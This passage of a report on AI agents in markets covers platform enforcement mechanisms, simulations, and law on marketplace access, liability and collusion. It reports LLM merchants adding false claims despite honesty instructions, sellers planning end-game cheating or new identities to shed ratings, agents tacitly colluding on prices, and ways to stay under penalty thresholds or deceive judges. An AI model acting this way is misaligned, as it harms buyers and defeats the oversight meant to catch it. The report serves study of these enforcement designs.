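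$$\frac{2 + v}{3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + \dots + f)},$$

where $v$ is the number of its reports that checks have confirmed and $f$ is the number they have rejected. A new agent scores 2/3. One false report lowers this to 1/3, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to get back to 2/3. After two false reports it needs 18, and after three it needs 36.

Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the platform checks the target once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but a report from an agent that scores 1/3 must be combined with others. The platform removes an agent only if the check finds a violation, so a false report reduces the reporter's influence but doesn't get the reporter removed from the market.

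The escalating penalties make it hard to hide false reports among true ones. If every report counted equally, an agent could file 300 reports, 100 of them false, and still score as well as a newcomer. With escalation, only nine of the 300 could be false.

At the same rate of correct removals, Ye and Steinhardt's best design made half as many wrongful removals as the original rule. The escalating score ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. But when prompts encouraged the bad agents to misuse reports, removing false reporters worked better in five of six combinations.

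The score could work poorly in a market that lasts longer than 15 rounds. An honest agent that is wrong one time in ten would score below a newcomer by its 30th report, and its score would keep falling. A permanent platform would probably need to stop counting old mistakes.

### When the platform sees only complaints

Sometimes a platform can't check a claim because only the seller knows the truth. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings for 30 competing merchants. Although the models were instructed to be honest, 63% to 80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure were false, depending on the model.

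The platform in this market saw only how many buyers complained. Some misled buyers never did, and about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake. Each round, a merchant's reputation $r$, between 0 and 1, recovered slightly and fell by

$$c\,(1 + 3.6r)\max(0,\ D - 0.075),$$

where $D$ is the complaint rate and $c$ sets the overall severity. The rule ignores complaint rates up to 7.5%, which protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. It is also up to 4.6 times as severe for merchants with a high reputation, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers question trusted sellers less and so complain less about the same lie.

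Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under five alternative penalties. Dishonest merchants lost sales as their reputations fell, which protected buyers.

But the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when each fall in reputation triggered a note prompting them to reconsider what they had recently changed. With a version of the note that stayed in their context, the rate of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that made the most false claims, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note sent at the same times had almost no effect.

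A penalty can therefore fail even when it is large enough to make honesty more profitable, if the agent doesn't connect the penalty with what it did. The runs lasted only five or six rounds, so the merchants had little time to make the connection themselves. A platform usually can't add notes to other people's agents, but an owner who was losing sales would have a reason to add them.

A merchant can also avoid the penalty by limiting how often it lies. If 30% of misled buyers complain, a tenth of its added claims can be false before the complaint rate passes 7.5%. If only 10% complain, half can be false, and if 7.5% or fewer complain, all the added claims can be false. Buyers don't complain about a lie they never discover, so the rule should work better for claims they can easily check, such as "waterproof", than for claims they can't, such as "organic".

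Deposits also depend on buyers discovering a product's true quality. Lei and colleagues tested deposits with ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers over ten rounds. With ratings alone, sellers sold about 46 low-quality products per run as high quality. When sellers could also attach a deposit to a listing, the number fell to 14 and buyers' total gains nearly doubled. The comparison puts ratings at a disadvantage, because buyers bought everything on offer and so a bad rating never lost a seller any sales.

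Deposits do have a clear advantage when a seller is about to leave, because a deposit is as much at risk on the last sale as on the first. In the market with ratings alone, every seller planned to cheat near the end, when its reputation would no longer matter.

### Eight mechanisms in one marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several kinds of enforcement over a longer period of 200 rounds. Eighteen agents using the model DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods. Each agent could make one of the goods. Making a unit lowered its utility by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other goods raised it by 3. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and send nothing back. The prompts told agents to care only about their own utility. Simple programs that always cheated joined in three waves,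 until they made up 16 of the 34 traders.

The table gives the average honest agent's total utility. Agents could send messages under every mechanism.

| Mechanism | First 50 rounds, before the cheats joined | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediator that carries out trades** | 359 | 1,556 |
| **Choice of trading partners** | 339 | 1,352 |
| **Regulator with rising penalties** | 318 | 1,288 |
| **Messages only** | 318 | 1,209 |
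| **Binding contracts** | 271 | 1,130 |
| **Public reputation scores** | 283 | 1,105 |
| **Complaints court** | 206 | 852 |
| **Paying to punish others** | 189 | 685 |

If both sides hand a trade to the mediator, neither can cheat, so there is nothing to detect or punish. The service was free, and agents used it for 58% of trades.

The regulator used escalating penalties adapted from *Institutional AI* (2026). An agent first got a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, and then a three-round suspension. The regulator penalized an agent if it cheated in more than 40% of its recent trades or repeatedly cheated the same partner. An agent could therefore cheat in a third of its trades without getting even a warning, if it spread the cheating across many partners.

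Contracts did much worse here than in the CoopEval public goods game. Agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each trade, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages.

In the complaints court, filing cost 1, a successful complaint brought the victim 3, and a failed one cost the filer another 2. Ng and Shen think the fee and the risk discouraged victims from filing. But a successful complaint left the victim with a net gain of 2, and the adjudicator could look up the trade in a public record, so a self-interested victim should usually have filed. They attribute the poor result for punishment to agents leaving it to others. Neither explanation fits the first 50 rounds, when agents with these options already did far worse than agents with only messages, because an option that hardly anyone uses shouldn't do that much damage.

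Chance may explain some of the gaps between mechanisms, because Ng and Shen ran each one only once, with one model. They later replaced the simple cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the mediated market. Across six versions of those instructions, the total ranged from 13% below the original result to 14% above it, while the mediator's lead over the second-best mechanism was only 15%.

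### Fallible judges and new identities

Real platforms will rarely have a record that settles every dispute, so they may use language models as judges. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, one model checked reports and, to score the results, a second decided which agents had really broken the rules. A stronger model agreed with the second model's verdicts on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the environment, and tended to find violations the second model had missed. The experiments didn't include agents that tried to deceive the judges, which would be an obvious strategy for an agent facing removal.

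These simulations also don't let a penalised agent return under a new identity, except for Lei and colleagues' market, where 63% of sellers showed an intention to shed bad ratings this way when ratings were the only safeguard. The reliability score would give agents the same incentive, since any agent scoring below 2/3 would do better as a newcomer. The platform could give newcomers a lower score, but it would then ignore an honest newcomer's report until another report backed it up.

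In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent whose reputation attracts customers, whom it can either serve or steal from. Suppose customers entrust 1,000 per period to an established agent. It can earn 60 per period in fees by being honest, or disappear with 700. If it values each period's income at 95% of the previous period's, its fees from now on are worth 1,200, more than the 700 it could steal, so it stays honest.

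If a new identity is free and attracts business of 100, the agent can steal 70 in every later period by taking a new name each time. That is more than the 60 it earned honestly. Each new identity would have to cost about 42 to keep the established agent honest.

A good reputation can make cheating more tempting. If the agent values each period's income at only 90% of the previous period's, its fees are worth 600, less than the 700 it could steal. Both amounts grow in proportion to its business, so the agents that customers trust most have the most to gain by cheating. A deposit can offset this if it also grows with the business, although Gatta and colleagues note that locking up money makes honest work less profitable.

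A deposit works even if nobody knows who owns the agent. If the platform ties each agent to a person, as some of the schemes against false names do, then bans, debts and legal liability can still apply to the owner under a new identity.

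## Who may field AI agents in markets, and who sets the rules

Amazon has tried to turn away AI agents sent by its own customers, and the dispute has reached a US appeals court. Such bans are more contentious than bans on agents that cheat a marketplace's customers, which few people would oppose.

### Whether a marketplace may refuse outside agents

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet came out that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to attach a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered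 Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. Its decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court concluded that the user had accessed the store with Perplexity's help, so Amazon would probably lose its claims against Perplexity. The judge wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The court left its ruling in place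 on 10 September.

The ruling concerns two anti-hacking laws, came before any trial, and doesn't give agents a right to enter. Amazon can still sue over its terms of service or try to block the assistant by technical means. An agent that contacts Amazon from its developer's own servers could still break the anti-hacking laws. The law could therefore treat two agents differently because of how their messages travel, even if they place identical orders and burden the store equally.

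Amazon says it needs to know when an agent is at work so that it can protect customers' data and shopping experience, and that it has to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers. Perplexity replies that Amazon is protecting its advertising revenue. eBay also restricts independent agents, and Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* attributes both companies' policies to a wish for control. While trying to keep other firms' agents out of its store, Amazon promotes its own agent, Buy for Me, which lets customers buy from other retailers without leaving Amazon, as described in EMARKETER's *Amazon implements guardrails as AI agents threaten traffic, ad revenues*.

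A marketplace's agent may not choose what is best for its user. Suppose one product would leave you 10 better off, while another would leave you 7 better off but earn the marketplace an extra 2 in advertising fees. The marketplace gains by having its agent choose the second, which leaves you 3 worse off than the first would. An agent you brought yourself would choose the first, unless its developer was also taking money from sellers.

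France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, warns in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) that advertising and partnerships could influence which products agents recommend. The advisory opinion is based on about 40 industry responses and on hearings. Agents also show users only a few offers, and an agent that reorders household goods automatically may never check whether a better one has appeared. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, so opening every marketplace to outside agents could let a few developers, rather than a few marketplaces, control what people buy.

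The opinion's main concern about access is that a firm with a dominant service could use that service to favour its own agent. For example, an operating system could reserve voice activation for its own assistant, an office suite could make its agent impossible to remove, or a firm could give outside agents less data than its own. EU law can treat such conduct as an abuse if the firm is dominant, whereas a small marketplace is generally free to choose which agents it allows. The opinion doesn't decide whether any company has broken the law.

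European authorities have already intervened to temporarily stop a platform from excluding rival AI assistants. In October 2025 Meta introduced terms that would bar assistants competing with Meta AI from WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December, before they had fully taken effect. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access at least until the Commission finishes its own investigation. Both authorities used interim measures, which let them act before deciding whether Meta had broken the law.

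A developer would find it harder to challenge its exclusion in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist usually has no duty to deal with its rivals. The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on very large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Amazon's marketplace is one, so it must not rank its own products above those of rivals. The act has no express rule on whether the marketplace must admit outside shopping agents.

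An unconditional right of access would prevent the marketplace from charging or turning away agents that overload its servers. The marketplace could instead apply the same terms to every agent, including its own, but equal terms can still be unfair. If a marketplace charges every agent 5 per order, an outside developer loses 5, while the marketplace pays the fee to itself. A regulator would therefore have to check both that everyone paid the fee and that it matched the harm or cost an agent causes.

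### Who answers for what an agent does

The Ninth Circuit held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's store, so the user may also be responsible for breaking its terms. UK regulators have concentrated on the firms that supply and deploy agents. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October 2026 they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers.

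The statement creates no new liability for agents. According to Loosemore's summary in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), its central point is that the law still applies to agents and to the firms that offer them. The regulators followed the statement with a letter to ministers on 16 November, complaining that firms launching agents had not always approached the regulators early or openly.

The CMA had already published guidance in March for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA expects staff to regularly review an agent's marketing, price information, refunds and complaint handling. The business must also correct the agent promptly if it breaks the rules, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable ones. These duties fall on the business, although another company will often have built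 the underlying model. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and since April 2025 it has not needed to go to court first.

A Canadian tribunal took a similar position in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

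Responsibility is harder to assign when several firms supply parts of an agent. One may provide the model, another the software that coordinates its work, and a third the data. SCL's *When AI Acts* explains that this makes data protection law harder to apply, because the law gives different duties to the "controller" that decides why and how to use personal data and the "processor" that handles it on the controller's behalf. Regulators' remits can also overlap. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF’s quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single retail assistant could concern all four regulators in the DRCF.

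One principle in economics is to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making an error that costs a shop 100, so the expected harm is 2. The developer could prevent the error for 1 per user, whereas a user would have to check every order, at a cost of 5. If users are liable, they will not check, because 5 is more than 2. They would pay the developer 1 for a safer agent, but only if they could tell which agents were safer. If the developer is liable, it will spend the 1 even if users don't ask for a safer agent.

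Users probably can't tell when an agent is serving them badly, since many people in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't notice which model had got them better bargains. This favours holding developers liable for faults in their agents, but not for harm that a user could easily have prevented, such as by not telling an agent to buy 40 concert tickets under false names. When a shop deploys an agent built from several firms' components, a customer may be unable to find out which one failed. If the shop has to pay the customer first and can then recover the money from its suppliers, the job of tracing the fault falls to the shop, which has contracts with them.

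### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law is harder to apply to agents that learn on their own to keep prices high, because their owners may never have communicated.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. But the EU's Court of Justice has long accepted that a firm may adapt intelligently to what it sees its rivals do. The UK's Competition Act 1998 uses the same concepts. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and courts don't treat parallel pricing alone as sufficient proof of one. The owners of such agents would therefore probably not have broken cartel law in any of these jurisdictions if each had chosen and instructed its agent independently.

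The answer can change if the owners use a common intermediary. In the *Eturas* case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system messaged agencies that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that courts could presume that agencies had taken part in a concerted practice if they knew of the message and did nothing to distance themselves from it. In the United States, the Justice Department sued the software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords had shared confidential data through its software, which then recommended rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' recent confidential data to set rents.

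Agents might also collude by exchanging messages. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee working under a firm's direction or control, so an owner can't escape liability by blaming the software. But courts haven't settled what happens if an agent colludes when its owner has told it not to.

The Autorité de la concurrence thinks tacit coordination is most likely if sellers rely on only a few different agents. It concluded in July that agents were still too limited for algorithmic cartels, because they couldn't yet negotiate or fully represent a shopper. That reasoning applies to shopping agents but not to sellers' pricing software, which doesn't need to negotiate with anyone. Margins at competing German petrol stations rose years ago after the stations apparently adopted such software.

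The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones, according to Shadow AI Watch. The reward is useful when an employee knows about a secret agreement, but when two agents have coordinated by watching each other's prices, there may be no agreement to report and nobody who knows about the coordination.

The law tolerates tacit collusion partly because courts would struggle to prevent it. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a judge can't sensibly order a manager to ignore how rivals will react to a price. Such an order is more practical for software because an investigator can test an algorithm, unlike a manager's mind, by feeding it a sequence of rival prices and watching how it responds. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning certain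 pricing algorithms outright, such as those that punish a rival for cutting its price.

Such a ban would miss some of the collusion described earlier. Agents that come to collude through spontaneous coupling don't punish anyone, and the GPT-4 sellers kept prices high even though they retaliated only mildly. A broader test might catch both cases but also forbid ordinary responses to competition, such as matching a rival's price.

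The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can also order changes to a market that isn't working well, after a market investigation, without showing that anyone broke the law. It could in principle require a marketplace to change which sellers it displays, or stop sellers' agents from seeing rivals' prices immediately. The EU has no general power like this, although some member states do. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition", but an appeals court ruled in 1984 that parallel conduct without an agreement qualifies only if there is also evidence of something like anticompetitive intent.

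### Whether agents should have an economy of their own

If regulators can't easily police what agents do in ordinary markets, they could instead keep agents partly out of those markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify such economies by whether somebody designed them or they emerged on their own, and by permeability, meaning how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge without a design unless people intervene.

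Permeability matters because agents can make mistakes faster than people can correct them. In May 2010, automated trading worsened a crash in which US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss in little more than half an hour. If agents trade only in credits that nobody can spend elsewhere, a similar crash would ruin the agents' plans without affecting anyone's savings. Tomašev and colleagues want people to choose the degree of separation deliberately, but they don't propose sealing off every agent.

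They also suggest giving each user's agent the same starting budget. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors each receiving the same number of clamshells and using them to bid for an island's resources. By his test, the division is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle.

Suppose two users, Gita and Hugo, each have 100 credits to spend on computing time. The operator sells a morning slot and an evening slot in separate second-price auctions, and the users can spend any leftover credits later.

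| | Value of morning slot | Value of evening slot | Slot won | Price paid | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gita** | 90 | 10 | Morning | 60 | 40 |
| **Hugo** | 60 | 40 | Evening | 10 | 90 |

Hugo would rather have had the morning slot, but not at that price. His evening slot and remaining credits are worth 130 to him, while Gita's slot and credits would be worth 100. Gita likewise values her own bundle at 130 and his at 100, so neither envies the other. If they had bid in pounds and Hugo had been rich enough to pay ten times as much for everything, he would have won both slots.

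Equal budgets make it more important to stop owners from using false names, because an owner who registers as five users gets 500 credits instead of 100. Equal budgets also don't make agents equally skilled. If the agents haggled instead of bidding in second-price auctions, a user with a better agent would get more out of 100 credits, just as the stronger model got better prices in Project Deal.

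A wall between credits and money is also hard to maintain if users want to trade across it. Hugo could offer Gita £20 for her unused credits, and she might accept. Players of online games have long sold virtual currency for real money against the publishers' rules. Preventing such sales blocks exchanges that benefit both users, but allowing them means the richer user can again buy the most computing time.

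*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes what society could lose by keeping agents out of ordinary markets. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using a market is costly. People have to find one another, agree on terms and make sure both sides keep to them. A trade worth 9 to the two sides together doesn't happen if it costs 10 to arrange, but if agents can arrange it for 1, the two sides gain 8.

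AI agents could also let designers use market mechanisms that people would find too tedious to use themselves. Matching mechanisms such as deferred acceptance work best when each participant ranks many options. Few people want to compare 200 flats or jobs, but an agent that knows its user's preferences could do it in minutes.

Shahidi and colleagues regard the overall effect of agents on welfare as a question for evidence, and one of their concerns is congestion. If 1,000 people each apply for five of 500 jobs, every employer receives ten applications on average. If agents make applying free and everyone applies for all 500, every employer receives 1,000 and can no longer tell from the applications who really wants the job. A small charge per application would reduce the congestion without keeping agents out. Sellers may also make their prices harder for agents to compare.

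The case for a wall therefore depends on what the agents trade. Inside a company that allocates its own computing time, credits may be all the agents need, and making them worthless elsewhere does little harm. But a shopping agent would have no purpose if it couldn't spend real money, so a spending limit suits it better. If the agent can spend at most £100 a day, its errors can't cost its user more than that in any one day, although the user would have to approve a £500 purchase personally.

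UK financial regulation appears closer to this approach than to a separate economy. The FCA's position in November 2026 was that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). In a French survey that the Autorité de la concurrence cites, 57% of respondents gave wanting to keep full control as a reason not to let an agent buy for them.

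### Platforms, states and standards bodies as designers

Somebody has to choose the spending limit, the size of the budgets and the price of an application. A platform usually knows the most about its own market because it sees every offer and sale, and it can test a new rule on some users before applying it to the rest. A regulator has to ask for such data or gather its own. France's Autorité de la concurrence gathered its own by putting the same shopping questions to two agents. For 100 questions about transport, ChatGPT cited 42 different websites and Gemini cited 112. Tests like this can show an outsider something about how agents direct demand, but not what each seller earned as a result.

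Better information doesn't give a platform a reason to use it in everyone's interest. Suppose a marketplace takes 10% of sales revenue in the earlier two-seller market. About 94 of 100 potential customers buy at the competitive price of 1.47, and about 73 buy at the monopoly price of 1.92. The platform earns about 14 either way, because the higher price makes up for the lost sales. It could make collusion harder by changing which seller it displays, but it has hardly any financial reason to do so unless customers start to leave.

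States have conflicts of interest as well. A government may want to protect a domestic AI developer, or issue too few licences in order to raise more money from them. But courts, elections and published decisions give people ways to object. Platforms usually respond to objections by saying that users agreed to their terms and can leave. This argument is reasonable when similar marketplaces compete for those users, but weak when most customers are on one platform. It doesn't apply to people or businesses that never joined, such as a shop that loses trade because of how a platform's agent ranks products.

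Loosemore, who helped found the UK's Government Digital Service, wants the government to state how personal agents may use public services. Otherwise, he argues, large technology companies will decide this in their own interests. Rules that develop for shopping may suit public services badly, because a failed purchase usually ends in a refund, while a mistake in a benefits claim could leave someone without an income.

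Each member of the DRCF acts under its own laws, and the forum can't break a deadlock between them, as Rijo (2026) points out in *DRCF*. The Autorité de la concurrence prefers to start with existing law and flexible guidance, partly because it thinks legislation takes too long. It thinks any new legislation should come from the EU rather than a single member state. An EU law would spare firms from following 27 versions of a rule, but a mistake in it would affect all 27 countries.

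Standards bodies and industry groups can set rules across many platforms. If five developers' agents each need a separate connection to each of 1,000 shops, that makes 5,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each agent and shop needs only one, for a total of 1,005. This helps small shops most. But the firms writing these protocols also have a stake in the market. Google and OpenAI have each developed one for shopping and sell agents that would use it. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, warns that a dominant firm could use control over a standard to impose its terms on shops and payment companies. It recommends open processes and open-source software.

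Each of these designers must choose between fairness and efficiency. In the earlier contract game, banning the price tool gave the highest total payoff but left one owner slightly worse off. A platform paid in proportion to the total would choose the ban, whereas a designer that cares more about avoiding harm would accept a lower total. Designers can use mechanism design to calculate the losses from each choice, but not to decide whose losses should count for more. This is a reason to leave choices with large consequences to a body that the affected people can hold to account.

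### Who can use each tool today

Platforms can use most of the tools in this field immediately, but only in the marketplaces they run. Public authorities can act across a whole market, though they usually need an existing law that covers the conduct.

| Tool | Platforms | Public authorities |
|---|---|---|
| **Entry fee** | Can charge agents for access to their own services | Need legislation to tax agents; regulators can charge fees to firms that they authorise |
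| **Licence** | Can approve some agents and refuse others | Can require authorisation where the activity already needs it, as in financial services |
| **Identity requirement** | Can put it in their terms, but may struggle to enforce it | Can apply existing identity checks, such as those for payments; a general register of agents would need legislation |
| **Disclosure** | Can require sellers and agents to reveal facts as a condition of access | Can enforce consumer law and rules on the ranking of products |
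| **Ban** | Can close accounts and block software | Can prohibit unlawful conduct, and sometimes order a platform to readmit a rival |

A marketplace can require AI agents to identify themselves but may not be able to enforce the rule. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify its agent, Perplexity declined, and the anti-hacking laws didn't help Amazon. A payment network may be better placed to insist, because an agent can't complete a purchase without paying. In November 2025, Visa introduced a protocol that lets shops distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious software. The EU's AI Act generally requires developers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this doesn't ensure that a marketplace knows when a customer is one.

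Licences still cover only specific activities. The UK has no general licence for shopping agents, but a firm may need the FCA's authorisation if its agent arranges loans or investments. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. Both platforms and states can impose bans, but the simulations with changing lists of models showed that a limited power to ban can make a market's rules easier to upset.

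People outside a platform usually can't change a rule that harms them and have to persuade someone who can. If the platform is dominant, a competition authority may order it to change the rule, as happened with WhatsApp. In the UK, the CMA can also set conduct requirements for firms it has designated as having "strategic market status", which since October 2025 have included Google in search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. A shop or customer harmed by unlawful conduct can sue for damages. But if a small platform's rule is lawful and no regulator has power over it, only the platform or a new law can change the rule. For instance, a seller that loses business because a marketplace switched to another lawful auction format can complain or leave, but has no right to the old format.
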